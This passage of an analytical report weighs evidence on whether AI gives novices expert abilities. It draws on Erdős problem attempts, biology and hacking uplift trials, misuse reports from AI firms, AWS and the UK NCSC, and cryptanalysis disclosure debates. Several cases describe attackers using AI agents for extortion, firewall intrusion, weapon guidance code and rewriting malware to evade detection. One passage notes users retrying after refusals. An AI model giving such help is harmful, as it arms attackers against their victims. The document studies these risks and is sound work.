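Price is the closest to a novice in these case reports. By his own account, he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets. His case shows that such a person can obtain an important new proof, but also why he needed help, first from Barreto, an undergraduate who saw that the result mattered, and then from experts willing to read it. Barreto was also one of two people who independently found an exact formula used in the paper.

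Other contributors know more mathematics. Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company, nearly completed a master's degree in the subject. He takes ideas from a language model, makes sure he understands them, then simplifies and extends them. Bloom told Quanta that before OpenAI's models began solving famous problems in May 2026, most of the new results had come from hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models. This surprised him because AI companies had paid so much attention to the list.

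He also complains that people who can't check what their AI produces post papers of 100 to 200 pages, with proofs that AI both wrote and checked, and that nobody will ever read them. Price's results reached mathematicians because he and Barreto found some who were willing to look. A formal proof checker can do part of the checking, but someone still has to confirm that the problem is open.

### Counting the attempts

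*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) examines 32,944 mathematics papers posted online between March and 20 August 2026. The share disclosing a substantive contribution by AI, such as help in constructing a proof, rose from 1.4% in March to 14.1% in August. These papers contained 717 records of work on a named open problem, 71% of them claims to have fully solved it.

The 71% is not a success rate. Jin and colleagues used a language model to extract the authors' claims and didn't check the mathematics. More importantly, people who made no progress generally didn't write a paper. The study also doesn't sort authors by how much mathematics they know.

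Most recorded attempts to solve Erdős problems with AI have failed. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of such attempts, in which one to two percent succeeded. A team led by Google DeepMind had its model examine 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, the team settled 13, five with apparently new solutions and eight by finding existing ones in the literature. The 13 out of 700 isn't a true success rate, because it includes the solutions found in the literature and because some of the 700 weren't really open. A later DeepMind agent resolved 9 of 353 formal statements, or 2.5%.

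Successes can make frequent headlines even when the success rate is low. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, a person who tries 50 different problems has a 64% chance of solving at least one, and readers will hear about that one. Weak checking also does more harm when the success rate is low. At 2%, even a check that is right 95% of the time would pass more than twice as many wrong proofs as correct ones.

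*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, summarises four weaknesses of this evidence that Tao listed in a 2026 lecture: failures go unreported, the cost is often secret, nobody knows how much skilled people steered the model, and the answer may already have been in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that reports rarely compare different models on the same problems.

Many of these case reports have ties to AI companies. Mishra-Sharma and the protein team reported on their own employer's models, and OpenAI staff led the collection of software projects. Schwartz is independent, but his account appeared on Anthropic's website. The paper on problem 1196 has an author at OpenAI, and an AI researcher gave Price and Barreto their subscriptions to the strongest version of ChatGPT. These ties affect which projects people hear about, because an AI company has little reason to publish an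 account of an employee who spent a week on an unfamiliar subject and produced nothing. They don't make the results false, and several of the writers are candid about errors.

Reports of failure are weak in a different way, because they go out of date. The MHCflurry developers succeeded about a year after Feldman gave up, and the model behind the agents that failed at Rackauckas's translations is long obsolete. A failure shows that a particular model couldn't do a task for a particular person, but it is poor evidence that current agents can't do it.

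Adamczewski and Bloom tried to avoid these problems by choosing 68 open Erdős problems in advance and reporting every result. They picked the most interesting and apparently difficult ones, gave each model up to $300 per problem, and accepted only proofs that a computer could verify. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four models solved none. As in CryptanalysisBench, nobody directed the agents, so these scores don't measure what a person like Price can add.

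## Controlled trials of people working outside their field

Adamczewski and Bloom chose their problems in advance and counted every failure, but they tested models working alone. In a controlled trial of people, researchers also choose the tasks in advance and count everyone who starts, including those who give up. They then compare the people who use AI with similar people who work without it.

Trials can also go unreported. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 researchers who had run or were running such studies. The researchers discussed 16 studies and didn't expect to publish three of them, for commercial or security reasons. The median study had 110 participants, which can be enough to detect a big effect on a task that half of people can do, but is far too few if almost everyone fails.

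### Eight weeks in a biology laboratory

Early laboratory trials were very small. The one Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* had ten participants. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran a much larger trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

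The tasks resembled stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The trial also included a warm-up in measuring tiny volumes of liquid and a separate task in measuring RNA. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods to use and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They had 39 four-hour sessions and could try each task as often as they liked.

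The trial randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The AI group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Firewalls kept the internet group from using AI, including the AI summaries in search engines. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using language models before being assigned to a group. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

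| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row shows the researchers' main measure, which they had chosen in advance. It represents four people with AI and five without.

### What nine completions can rule out

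If AI made no difference, each of the nine people who finished was about equally likely to be in either group. The AI group would then include four or more of the nine finishers about 76% of the time (exact P = 0.759). The result is therefore no evidence that AI helped, and only weak evidence that it didn't.

The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Since the internet group's rate was 6.6%, AI might have cut the success rate to below 2% or raised it to about 17%. With five completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed about 13 for a statistically significant benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had a 36% chance of detecting a benefit if AI doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if it tripled them.

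The researchers had expected many more people to finish. They planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The result rules out a gain that large under these conditions. At a true rate of 40.4%, about 31 of the 77 people with AI would have finished. Only four did, which chance can't plausibly explain.

Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants can swing a result like this, because a person has to succeed at all three tasks. The same people also seem to have tended to succeed at everything. In the internet group, 18% assembled the DNA and 12% produced the virus, which they could attempt only after succeeding with the cells. If these successes were unrelated, about 2% of the group would have managed both, but 6.6% did. In the AI group, about 3% would have managed both, but 5.2% did. A few unusually capable people probably account for most of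 the completions, and they were assigned to their groups at random.

### Progress short of completion

Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 smaller steps within the tasks. At 21 of them, the AI group had a higher completion rate. The steps aren't independent, so this is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the fourth, so if a few more people in one group make a good start, that group can stay ahead at every later step.

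The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated the probability of any benefit at about 85%. They added this analysis after the trial because so few people had completed the tasks.

The clearest gain was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded more often and about six days sooner, though the difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it (P = 0.025). However, Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks, which raises the chance of a false positive, and leaving out people who dropped out means the comparison is no longer fully randomized. AI probably helped with growing cells, but the evidence for the other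 tasks is much weaker.

As the weeks passed, participants with AI found it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because they were struggling with skills that are easier to show than to describe. Heavier users of AI were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

These novices also had more relevant knowledge than the term suggests. Half were studying or had studied a biological science, and only 18% came from the humanities or other non-scientific fields. Hong and colleagues found no sign that previous experience in biology changed how much AI helped, but only the cell task had enough successes to test this.

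### The mistakes made on screen

At first, the DNA task seemed to show that manual skill was the main obstacle. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials for the task and 56 appeared to have requested the right ones, but only 12 succeeded.

For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio took a closer look by reading participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Many participants had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 of the 60 used a combination that couldn't work, and four more chose the right pieces but the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did.

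The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore up to 41%, compared with 21% based on the original count. The true rate for the whole group may be lower, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But choosing the pieces means comparing sequences on a screen, which takes no manual skill, and the models' advice about it was often bad.

Rodriguez and colleagues find that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better, so the trial is a poor guide to what novices could do with current models. Newer models may remove the errors on screen and leave novices with only the manual difficulties, which 12 of the 29 people who got that far overcame.

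### Biology questions answered on a computer

In the same month as the laboratory results, researchers from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers, published a study with a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest.

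Ten of the novices had backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology. They answered the written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one coding task, with or without AI.

AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly three-and-a-half-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. At 5% accuracy, the odds of a correct answer are 1 to 19, and multiplying them by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%. The gain is large, although novices with AI still got about five out of six answers wrong.

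Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four question sets for which the researchers had expert scores. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts without AI scored 22%. Experts scored higher on a molecular biology test, with 33% to the novices' 25%.

The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes. This weakens the comparison between the two groups, because the experts might have scored much higher with more time. The extra time can't explain why the novices did better with AI than without it, since they had the same limit in both cases.

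The sample is also smaller than it looks, because six of the eight sets depend on the same ten people. Most of those who answered written questions were paid staff, and some participants had experience testing language models. A few found questions from the public tests online, although the researchers asked them not to look at the answers.

AI made no clear difference in one of the eight sets, a long virology problem on which the novices scored 58% without it and 53% with it. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper behind the problem, and they suspect this removed much of AI's advantage, which would have been finding the right source.

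The models often did better without the novices. On the molecular biology test, AI alone scored 49%, nearly twice as much as novices using AI. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. The models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of medical scenarios, while members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than the control group. People using AI have to give it the right information and recognise the useful part of its answer, and they often fail at one or the other.

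### Why the two biology results differ

The simplest explanation is that a model can supply an answer but can't do the laboratory work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two studies, concludes that the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. Chan and colleagues also take the results to mean that AI may help novices much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work.

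Manual skill is surely part of the explanation, but the studies differ in other ways. A written question has one correct answer, and a novice who copies it from the model gets full credit. In the laboratory, a novice has to get a series of decisions right, and a mistake may go unnoticed for days. The laboratory participants had 156 hours in total, but they had to divide them among five tasks and wait for cells to grow.

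Practice may also matter. Ten participants in the computer study used AI repeatedly for two months, whereas the laboratory participants began with a four-hour lesson. The laboratory participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of them never gave the model an image, even when troubleshooting an experiment.

A trial of computer hacking helps separate these explanations because it involved no manual work. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned the trial from RAND, and Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people with varying technical skill attempted three simulated attacks. Half of them could use AI chatbots.

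Most of the estimated gains from AI in completing an attack weren't statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without it. This suggests that manual skill isn't the only obstacle, because AI should have helped a lot if it were. Novices benefited most on the early questions; similarly, the laboratory participants made more progress without completing more of the core work.

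Long tasks are therefore difficult for novices using chatbots, even when all the work is done on a computer. They also make it harder for a trial to detect a benefit from AI. Suppose a task has five steps, and AI raises the chance of success at each from 50% to 60%. The chance of completing all five rises from about 3% to 8%. In groups of 77, about two people would finish without AI and six with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

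The AI in the hacking trial could refuse requests, an obstacle that the laboratory trial had removed. Half of the people with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those people needed at least three more attempts to get help. Refusals may explain some of the lack of benefit in the hacking trial, but they can't explain why so few people in the laboratory trial finished.

### What the forecasters and organisers learned

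The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the laboratory results before they came out. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The 17 virologists were the least accurate, with median predictions of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, with 8% and 16%.

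The virologists expected almost a third of beginners to succeed without AI, an error that fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's observation that experts forget how much they know. The group was too small to be confident that virologists in general are worse at predicting such results, but their answers are a reason to be wary of relying on specialists' intuitions about what novices can do.

After learning the results, the forecasters expected 7% of people with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those predictions may be too low, given what Rodriguez and colleagues found about newer models. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of people causing a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

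Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, set out five lessons from it in a post for METR, where he works. One is that a careful trial takes too long to fit between finishing a model and releasing it. Developers launched four new leading models while this trial was running, and the AI group had access to GPT-5 for only about the last third of it. Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year, with several models in each, to check whether developers' quicker tests still predict what people can do. This would work only if developers could strengthen a model's safeguards after release, which they can't do for a copy that someone has already downloaded.

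His second lesson is that skilled staff are harder to find than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million he gives for LAB-Bench, one of the main biology benchmarks, but it took four people more than a year of concentrated work. His third lesson is that some of the most important trials will be much harder to run. For example, to test whether AI helps a team of experts do something new, researchers would have to recruit the experts and decide what counts as success when nobody knows the answer.

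Righetti also warns that a trial may underestimate or overestimate what happens in real life. Its results depend on both the model and its users' ability to get help from it, and real users might have months to learn or better tools built around the model. But Active Site supplied a laboratory, materials and paid time, which a novice working alone would have to find. Finally, Righetti urges AI developers to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because good safeguards take months to develop.

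### Professionals doing another occupation's work

Trials in companies more closely resemble the situation of the HAWK operator, a professional working outside their own specialty. At IG, distance from the field limited the gain from AI. Marketing specialists using AI wrote to the web analysts' standard, but technologists using it did not.

A Boston Consulting Group experiment published in 2024 found less of a barrier. About 480 of the firm's consultants attempted data-science tasks, some with GPT-4 and some without, and the firm compared their results with those of its own data scientists. On a coding task, consultants using GPT-4 reached 86% of the data scientists' average score, 49 percentage points more than consultants without it. Those using GPT-4 who had never written code reached 84%.

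The two tasks require different amounts of judgement from the user. The consultants had to clean and combine data, and a person who can't program can still run the code and see whether it produces a sensible table. The technologists at IG had to recognise good marketing copy, and their edits made the AI's drafts worse. This suggests that distance from the field limits the gain from AI most when the user has to judge or improve its output.

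RAND's hacking trial is weak evidence against the idea that distant outsiders gain less from AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical skills, but these estimates are too uncertain to establish that novices gained more. Novices also generally start from a lower level and have more room to improve, so they can gain more and still finish behind. The experiments at IG and Boston Consulting Group are a better test of whether AI can replace training, because they compared outsiders with people who do the work for a living.

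### From chatbots to agents

In most of these trials, participants asked a chatbot for advice, decided whether to trust it and did most of the work themselves. By contrast, the agents that attacked HAWK and AES worked for days, running programs, reading the results and trying again, with only occasional messages from a person.

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) is RAND's follow-up to its hacking trial. The researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved every one in less than an hour, and the model use cost under $20 in total. The people in the original trial had eight hours, and almost none could solve the harder challenges.

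Sperisen and colleagues used simple prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. Beyond that, they supervised only lightly, mainly to deal with programs that had stopped responding. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges.

That conclusion is plausible, but no novices took part. The researchers knew that the challenges had solutions and how to tell a stalled program from a slow one. In at least one case, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the target system. Nobody was defending the targets. A trial could show whether novices using agents run into trouble that the researchers avoided.

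The only large comparison of people using agents had a different result. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day hacking competition run by the training company Hack The Box. Of the 1,078 teams, 120 used agents. Experienced teams did much better with them, while less-skilled teams did worse. This wasn't a randomised trial, so the teams that used agents may have differed from the others in ability or effort. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a novice will get as much from an agent as the researchers at RAND did.

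There is still no comparable evidence from the laboratory. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described larger gains with newer models as something future trials might find. *From Protocol to Pipette* identifies another gap in the evidence: what happens when a novice designs an experiment with AI and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. Anthropic's protein project worked much like this, with outside companies making and testing the designs. A novice working this way wouldn't be held back by a lack of manual skills, as Active Site's participants were.

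## Records of real use and misuse

If agents are giving more people expert abilities, signs of this should also appear outside trials, in the work people do and the crimes they commit. Companies and governments have records of both, but they rarely know much about the user's skills.

### What people use agents for

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 agent tools, such as programs for sending emails or editing files, that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. All use the Model Context Protocol, the most common standard for connecting agents to other software. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. Over the same period, tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of use.

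Stein matched the tools to occupations in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of jobs. This shows what kind of work a tool supports, but not who is doing it. A software engineer and an accountant who download the same programming tool look identical in the data. Cryptanalysis would probably look like software development, because the agents spend much of their time writing and running programs.

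The share of new tool packages that showed signs of being written with AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Some of the people who made these may not have known how to program, but most were probably developers saving time. Stein also cites a survey of 306 people who had put agents to work, mainly on tasks with few steps. If that is still typical, long projects like the HAWK attack are unusual.

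To measure capability diffusion at work, researchers would need to know each user's occupation, which occupation the task normally belongs to, and whether the result was good.

### Criminals who seemed unable to program

Reports of misuse give more detail about individuals. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal in Britain who sold ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The kits cost between $400 and $1,200 on criminal forums. Anthropic concluded that the seller had little technical expertise, because they seemed unable to build the difficult parts or fix problems without Claude. Anthropic judged the software capable, but the report names no victims and gives no sales figures.

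Anthropic also describes North Koreans who use false identities to get remote jobs at Western technology companies and earn money for the regime. North Korea used to train such workers for years, which limited how many it could deploy. The workers Anthropic observed seemed unable to write basic code or a professional email without Claude. Anthropic inferred this from their questions, which ranged from how to set up a project to what a smiley face meant. The workers still passed interviews and kept their jobs.

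This case is unusually relevant because the employers kept paying for the work, which is a check of sorts on its quality. But the work was mostly routine, with 61% of the activity spent building the visible parts of websites and apps and only 3% on servers. The FBI estimates that these schemes earn North Korea hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but that figure doesn't show how much AI has added.

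Someone who relies on AI for everything may still be able to work without it. Anthropic's report also covers a Russian-speaking malware developer who knew the inner workings of Windows well but still relied heavily on Claude to write the code. This developer might have looked as unskilled as the ransomware seller to someone who saw only the requests for code.

Another criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and demanded ransoms of $75,000 to over $500,000. Claude selected which data to take and helped to work out how much to demand. But the attacker had given it a file of preferred methods, which suggests some experience, so the case is better evidence that one person can now do the work of a team than that an unskilled person can do the work of an expert. Anthropic doesn't say whether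 any victims paid.

### The firewall intruder

Amazon Web Services had better evidence of an attacker's skill because it could see what went wrong. Its report *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking person or small group that got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The intruder had left plans, notes and source code on a publicly readable server.

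AWS judged from these files that the intruder's own skill was low to medium. The intruder could run standard hacking tools and automate routine tasks, but struggled whenever a victim's network didn't match the AI's plan. The AI-written programs worked in ordinary conditions but failed in unusual ones.

The firewalls had weak passwords and no second login step, so the intruder could get in without exploiting a software flaw. In several organisations, the intruder then copied the entire database of login credentials. The intruder also looked for backup servers, which attackers often do before installing ransomware, but AWS doesn't report that any ransomware followed.

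The intruder mostly failed against better defences and usually moved on to easier targets. The notes record repeated attempts on systems whose owners had already fixed the relevant flaw or closed the way in. The intruder described one victim's most important systems as "well-protected".

This fits the prediction that outsiders do best where results are easy to check. Anyone can tell whether a password works, but it takes expertise to work out why an attack failed on an unfamiliar system, and the intruder couldn't do it even with help from at least two companies' models. Having many possible targets also makes up for a low success rate. If one firewall in a hundred has a weak password, an attacker who tries 60,000 will get into about 600.

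AWS believes an operation of this size would once have needed a larger and more skilled team. That is plausible, given how much software the intruder produced. But criminals were guessing passwords on a large scale long before language models, and the hacking tools were already free to download, so it is hard to say how much of the harm AI caused.

### Lone attackers, students and spies

By September 2026, Anthropic was making a stronger claim. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, includes the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The table summarises four of its cases.

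| Attacker | Evidence of skill | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| A French-speaking political activist working alone | No background given | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Links to a group known for large data thefts | Reached systems holding tens of millions of airline passengers' records |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Degree courses in computing; one had interned at a security company | Targeted about fifty organisations and found unknown flaws in a security product |
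| A Russian espionage group | Methods and targets typical of state espionage | Stole email from at least eight organisations |

The activist is the most likely example of someone whom AI made far more capable. This person used stolen access to Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in website software, and the attack worked against at least four sites. The activist also took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, and built a search engine for looking up members of a political movement by name. Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning "low-level" activists into serious threats, but it doesn't say what this one could do before using AI, and an experienced programmer could have left the same evidence.

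Anthropic has a more specific reason to doubt the expertise of the ShinyHunters affiliates, who often gave agents a general goal, such as finding valuable data, and may not have understood the systems they were in. Agents did nearly all the work in one theft that affected about 200 organisations. But one of the attackers claimed to have earned legitimate rewards for reporting security flaws to two of the companies they extorted. Earning such rewards normally takes some skill, so an attacker who doesn't need to understand every victim's network isn't necessarily a novice.

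The two undergraduates were not novices either, since they were studying a closely related subject and one was applying for a job in offensive hacking. Their group's agents searched for flaws around the clock, and one automated search produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. This is impressive for a group that includes students, but it provides little evidence about what people without technical training can do.

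The Russian group already had the skills and used AI to work faster. Whenever a security product detected the group's malware, its AI agents rewrote the code until the product no longer detected it. Anthropic's 2025 report describes a similarly capable Chinese group that used Claude for nine months against targets in Vietnam, apparently including major telecommunications companies. These cases matter for security, but they aren't evidence that AI is giving expert abilities to people who lacked them.

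Anthropic argues that the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. If so, investigators will find it harder to tell an unskilled attacker with good agents from a skilled one, and Anthropic's own judgements of attackers' skill will be less certain.

### Weapons engineers and biologists

A group in northern Yemen is a closer parallel to the HAWK operator. According to Anthropic, its members were developing guided rockets and missiles and used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write guidance software. They gave several copies of Claude different jobs, such as writing and reviewing code. Anthropic says the people in its weapons development cases already had expertise in the hardware, so the Yemeni group seems to have used AI to supply skills it lacked in a related field.

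The group test-fired a rocket, and the test appears to have failed, since members asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. Its safeguards had blocked many but not all of their requests. The members had also built simulation software that runs without Claude, so banning their accounts couldn't stop them from using it.

The people in the same report's five biological cases were all working scientists, not novices, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm. One was planning research on bird flu. Anthropic's safeguards limited this person to its weakest models, and the company judged that those models gave mainly clerical help. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

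We can't tell from these cases whether AI helps novices make biological weapons. Novices may not be trying, the safeguards may be stopping them early, or Anthropic may have chosen not to publish what it found.

### Violent extremists

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, treat the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as the number of attempted attacks multiplied by their success rate and the damage each successful attack does. They judge that AI help with planning will probably raise the number of attempts and the success rate. They are less sure that it will make attacks more severe, because major practical barriers to carrying one out remain.

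Kempkey and colleagues have moderate confidence in this judgment, partly because people have used AI in documented plots. But a plotter's conversations with a chatbot show only that AI played a part in the planning. To show that it made a difference, investigators would need evidence that the plan improved or that the plotter would otherwise have given up. They also stress that they are judging the direction of any change, not its size, and that their conclusions assume such groups will get access to capable AI.

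Violent groups can become more capable without AI. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. Kempkey and colleagues argue that people in conflict zones learn practical skills that AI can't supply, such as how to use a weapon under real conditions, and that human skill has been what spread from these zones so far. An increase in sophisticated attacks would therefore not be enough to show that AI was responsible.

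### Forecasts and reports from Britain

AI companies can see what attackers ask for, and national security agencies also get reports from victims. In 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast that AI would greatly help novice hackers with phishing and similar tricks, though their ability would be starting from a low level. In 2025, it predicted that in the near term only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations. It expected most other groups to adapt commercial and open models.

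In September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, an article on the news site The Record, that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but that there had been no comparable rise in attacks. This had begun to change by 24 November. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, affecting organisations in several sectors. The attackers were using agent software originally written for security testing, along with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

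The NCSC added that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. This suggests that AI is making familiar attacks faster and cheaper. The agency's annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), similarly predicts gains in speed, scale and efficiency, but little change in what attackers want.

AI agents may still be spreading some hacking skill to novices. A typical attacker already knows how to use hacking tools, but someone who doesn't may gain a lot from an agent that can use them. The number of AI-assisted attacks doesn't measure how many of the attackers are new to hacking.

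### Who gets noticed

Published cases probably overrepresent careless people. AWS could read the firewall intruder's notes only because the intruder had left them in public, and a more careful attacker of similar ability might have left nothing to find. Anthropic similarly says that in biology, people who state harmful aims openly are often not very sophisticated, while more capable ones can make their requests look like ordinary research. The cases investigators find may therefore make people who misuse AI look less skilled than they are.

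AI companies also have a limited view of what people do with other models. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Chinese researcher who was building software for planning attacks on air defences and also ran a model on a private network. A platform for virologists used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. If someone works entirely with an open-weight model on their own computer, the company that made the model cannot see what they do.

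Anthropic says that it published its most notable cases and that they aren't typical. It doesn't say how many unskilled people asked for help with an attack and didn't succeed. As with the Erdős problems, a few striking successes can occur even when the success rate is very low. The cases may also understate what the best AI can do, because none of the attackers described here used Anthropic's strongest models, the Mythos and Fable classes.

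A large output doesn't always lead to much harm. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on about 70 fake news sites, but most of the articles that Anthropic identified attracted little attention from real readers.

The greatest difficulty is knowing what would have happened without AI. Anthropic tries to estimate uplift, but it can observe only what people did with AI. Its claim that a campaign would once have needed a team of skilled operators is an expert judgement, and such judgements can be badly wrong. The virologists, for example, overestimated how many beginners would succeed in the laboratory trial.

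Aguirre and colleagues found no clear benefit in RAND's hacking trial, which had a comparison group, but this doesn't contradict the evidence from the firewall intruder. The trial's participants had to attack the systems they were given, whereas the intruder could abandon any difficult target and look for an easier one. A person with modest skills may therefore do far more damage in the real world than their performance in a trial would suggest.

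## Publishing, withholding and restricting AI-assisted cryptography research

A practical attack on a widely used signature scheme would threaten everyone who relies on it, whereas an intruder who guesses passwords harms one organisation at a time. All of the scheme's users would have to replace it, so anyone who finds such an attack must decide whom to tell, when, and in how much detail. AI companies made at least three decisions of this kind in 2026. By December, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects government communications, was considering whether to take some such decisions away from the companies.

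### Why cryptographers publish attacks

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, published six rules for military ciphers. The best known, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. When thousands of people use a system, somebody will eventually lose or sell a manual. An army can't easily replace the whole system when that happens, but it can change a key quickly.

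The principle concerns designs, so the case for publishing attacks requires a further argument. People trust a scheme because capable cryptographers have tried to break it and failed. If researchers kept successful attacks secret, outsiders could not tell a sound scheme from a broken one.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, defends this tradition (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She accepts that researchers should take care over disclosing attacks on systems in use, especially when people need time to respond, but she objects to slowing the research itself because adversaries would continue theirs. She discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

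Green argues in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026) that an attack published now can stop people from adopting a weak post-quantum scheme, because much of the world is moving from older public-key schemes to post-quantum ones. The attack on HAWK is an example. Had it appeared ten years after HAWK was standardised, users would have had to replace the scheme.

### What secrecy can protect

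A software maker can send out a repair for a programming mistake, but a weakness in a cryptographic scheme's mathematics usually forces users to change the scheme or its parameters, which can be slow. The NSA estimates that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach all national security systems, which carry classified and other sensitive military or intelligence information (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*). In a release of 2 December, the NSA also warns about the algorithms that devices use to check that their own software is genuine. Owners may be unable to update these during the device's life, and may have to buy new hardware (reprinted in Design & Reuse, *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*).

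Attackers can copy a method the day it is published, and AI shortens the time needed to turn a paper into a working program. With AI help, Saarinen took two days to implement the attack on HAWK that Nelson and colleagues, a separate group from Anthropic's, had described in a June paper.

A broken hash function can remain dangerous for years. Wang's team broke MD5 in 2004, and in 2012 investigators found that a spying program called Flame had used an MD5 collision to forge a Microsoft certificate. The forgery worked because part of Microsoft's system still accepted MD5 despite years of public warnings. But the Dutch cryptanalyst Marc Stevens worked out that Flame's makers had used an unpublished variant of the attack, so keeping the academic work secret might not have stopped them.

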